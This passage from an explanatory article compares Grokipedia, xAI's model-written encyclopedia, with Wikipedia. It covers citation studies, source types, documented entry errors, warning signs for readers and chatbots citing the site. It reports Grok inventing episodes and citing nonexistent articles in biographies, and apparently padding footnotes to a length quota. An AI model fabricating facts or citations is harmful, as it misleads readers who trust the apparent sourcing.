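| Citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| Academic works | 26.7% | 9.9% | 61.8% | 35.8% |
| News | 43.5% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Charities and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| Posts by private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a sample of 400 citations. Where the two models disagreed, human checkers usually disagreed with each other too, so small differences between similar categories may not mean much. The gap in academic sources is too large to be explained by these disagreements.

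The gap in citation density was much smaller for core topics. Grokipedia's density hardly changed between entries, at about 21 extra citations for every 1,000 extra words, while Wikipedia's varied widely. Mehdizadeh and colleagues write that the steady rate is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they can't show that xAI set one. If Grok does add footnotes by length, their number is a poor measure of how well it researched the subject.

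### Why the studies seem to disagree about academic sources

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. That seems to contradict the later finding that Grokipedia cites a smaller share of academic work.

The main reason is that the first study counted websites and the second counted the works cited. The blog post *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2* points out that Wikipedia's academic citations usually go through doi.org, a shared address for research papers. Others link to Google Books or cite printed books without a link.

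Suppose a Wikipedia article cites ten papers through doi.org and ten scholarly books through Google Books, while its Grokipedia counterpart cites five papers on five publishers' websites. The Grokipedia article cites more academic websites, even though the Wikipedia article cites four times as many academic works.

The samples differed too. The first study covered nearly every entry at launch, but the 100 most-cited sites accounted for only 25% of Grokipedia's citations and 30% of Wikipedia's. The second covered prominent subjects almost a year later. The second study is the better measure of how much scholarship the entries cite, but its findings may not apply to obscure subjects, where fabrications are hardest to notice.

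Grokipedia had twice as many citations as Wikipedia in the first study but fewer per article in the second (258 against 337), probably also because the samples differed. Wikipedia's volunteers had worked on the most-revised articles for years, so those articles already had long reference lists.

### Weak sources and false statements

None of these figures measures accuracy, since a think tank's report can be right where a journal article is wrong. The three comparisons also did not test whether the citations supported individual claims. Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest that future research do this.

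PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, looked at passages where Grokipedia differed from Wikipedia. It found new material without references, material that the citations did not support, and misleading or opinionated claims. These findings do not show how common such faults are.

The journalist Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him and found 32 errors, as he reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). He found none in his 700-word Wikipedia article, which would have contained four at Grokipedia's rate. Only seven of the 32 errors seemed to be entirely invented. A second Grokipedia entry had merged Adair with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002.

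Other people's entries went wrong in different ways:

- **Invented criticism.** Savage's entry had the basic facts of his career right, but it described episodes that never happened and cited articles that don't exist. In Savage (2026), in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, he blames an instruction to present a conservative viewpoint. That is his inference.
- **Errors copied from sources.** Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, traced several inaccuracies in his entry to bad sources, according to Sanger, in *Grokipedia*.
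- **A false claim with a real source.** An entry stated that Renée DiResta's research team had censored 22 million tweets. In DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she calls this a hallucination, but she also traces it to a commentator who had made the claim. If so, Grok repeated somebody else's falsehood, and a check of the claim against its source would have found nothing wrong.

Not every specialist found fabrications. *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), a blog post by an enthusiast who has written about the form's modern revival, reports no outright fabrications in the sections on the revival but still calls the entry "dangerously almost accurate".

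These cases can't provide an error rate, because people are more likely to write about an entry that is badly wrong. A blind test like the one on gene articles would be a better guide. WikiCrow did better than Wikipedia in that test, so entries written by a model aren't necessarily less accurate.

### Which warning signs are left?

Many of the signals that help on Wikipedia don't work on Grokipedia. Every entry has the same author, so readers can't use an account's history to tell a careful contributor from a hoaxer. The formatting is uniform, and a perfect AI-text detector would flag everything Grok wrote, so neither would help separate fabricated entries from accurate ones.

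Readers also lack a full editing history, so they can't always tell when a sentence appeared or what else changed with it. An earlier mention of the subject elsewhere on the site is weak evidence, because the same model probably wrote that too.

The cited sources are still available to check. A search would have shown that the articles cited against Savage did not exist.

Readers can also compare an entry with another encyclopedia. PolitiFact found problems in the passages that differed from Wikipedia, so those are a sensible place to start. The comparison misses falsehoods that appear in both versions. The fictional composer's biography that lasted until February 2026 was still on Wikipedia when Grok was copying articles, although Grok mostly chose widely read ones.

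Some entries contain clues of their own. Grokipedia sometimes includes the model's "reasoning" in the text, according to *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2*. Like a leftover chatbot reply on Wikipedia, this suggests nobody read the entry before it went online. Entries can also contradict each other, as when two entries give the same Bill Adair incompatible careers.

A citation to Grokipedia itself is another warning sign. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 269 such citations in 29 of their 1,000 entries. They had found none in 69 entries from November 2025, but that is only weak evidence that these citations are new. If 2.9% of entries had cited Grokipedia then too, a random sample of 69 would have included none of them about 13% of the time.

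### Is Wikipedia a fair standard?

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn against treating Wikipedia as an unbiased standard, because its editors are unevenly distributed by country and gender, and companies pay for undisclosed edits. Wikipedia also requires published sources, so it can reproduce inequalities in who gets published. In an article listed by Trinity College Dublin, the researcher Taha Yasseri accepts that Wikipedia is biased but argues that Musk's alternative "will be the same at best".

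Adair also sees some value in Grokipedia. His Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events and includes no criticism of his work, while Grok found details in obscure parts of the internet. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI for that kind of research.

Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ more clearly in how people can challenge a bias or an error. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees Grokipedia as a return to an older, centralised approach. Wikipedia editors with opposing views argue in public and can undo each other's changes, whereas xAI's model makes the decisions on Grokipedia. A slant in the model's instructions could affect millions of entries at once.

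One advantage of central control is that xAI could correct a fault that recurred throughout the site by rewriting every affected entry at once, which volunteers could not do. But someone at xAI would first have to notice the fault and want to correct it.

Grokipedia may even have drawn more attention to Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia launched, the biographies that also had a Grokipedia entry got more readers and more human edits. Editing rose most where the two versions differed most.

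### Do chatbots rely on it?

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but far less often than Wikipedia. In a March 2026 count reported by DiResta and Robertson, Ahrefs, which analyses web traffic and searches, found roughly 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers and about 25 million to Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. Most of the Grokipedia citations were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the site also often appears in ordinary Google results.

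Direct readership is harder to judge. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, but Grokipedia's own counter showed over 83 million views since launch for the entry on Barack Obama alone. At June's rate, the whole site would get only about 60 million visits in nine months. Bots may account for many of the views, or the counter may be wrong.

Because chatbots cite Grokipedia, its mistakes can reach people who never visit the site, though a citation count doesn't show how many of the cited statements were false. A correction on the site won't change an answer that somebody has already read. While the site was frozen, chatbots that cited it could also repeat information that was months out of date.

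There is little evidence on whether language models give extra weight to text because it looks like an encyclopedia entry. A search tool might choose a Grokipedia page because it ranks highly, matches the wording of the question or is the only page on the subject. Human readers seem to respond to an encyclopedia's name, but that doesn't show that models do. To find out, researchers could give a model two conflicting claims, one in an encyclopedia entry and one in a forum post, then swap the formats and see whether its answer changes.
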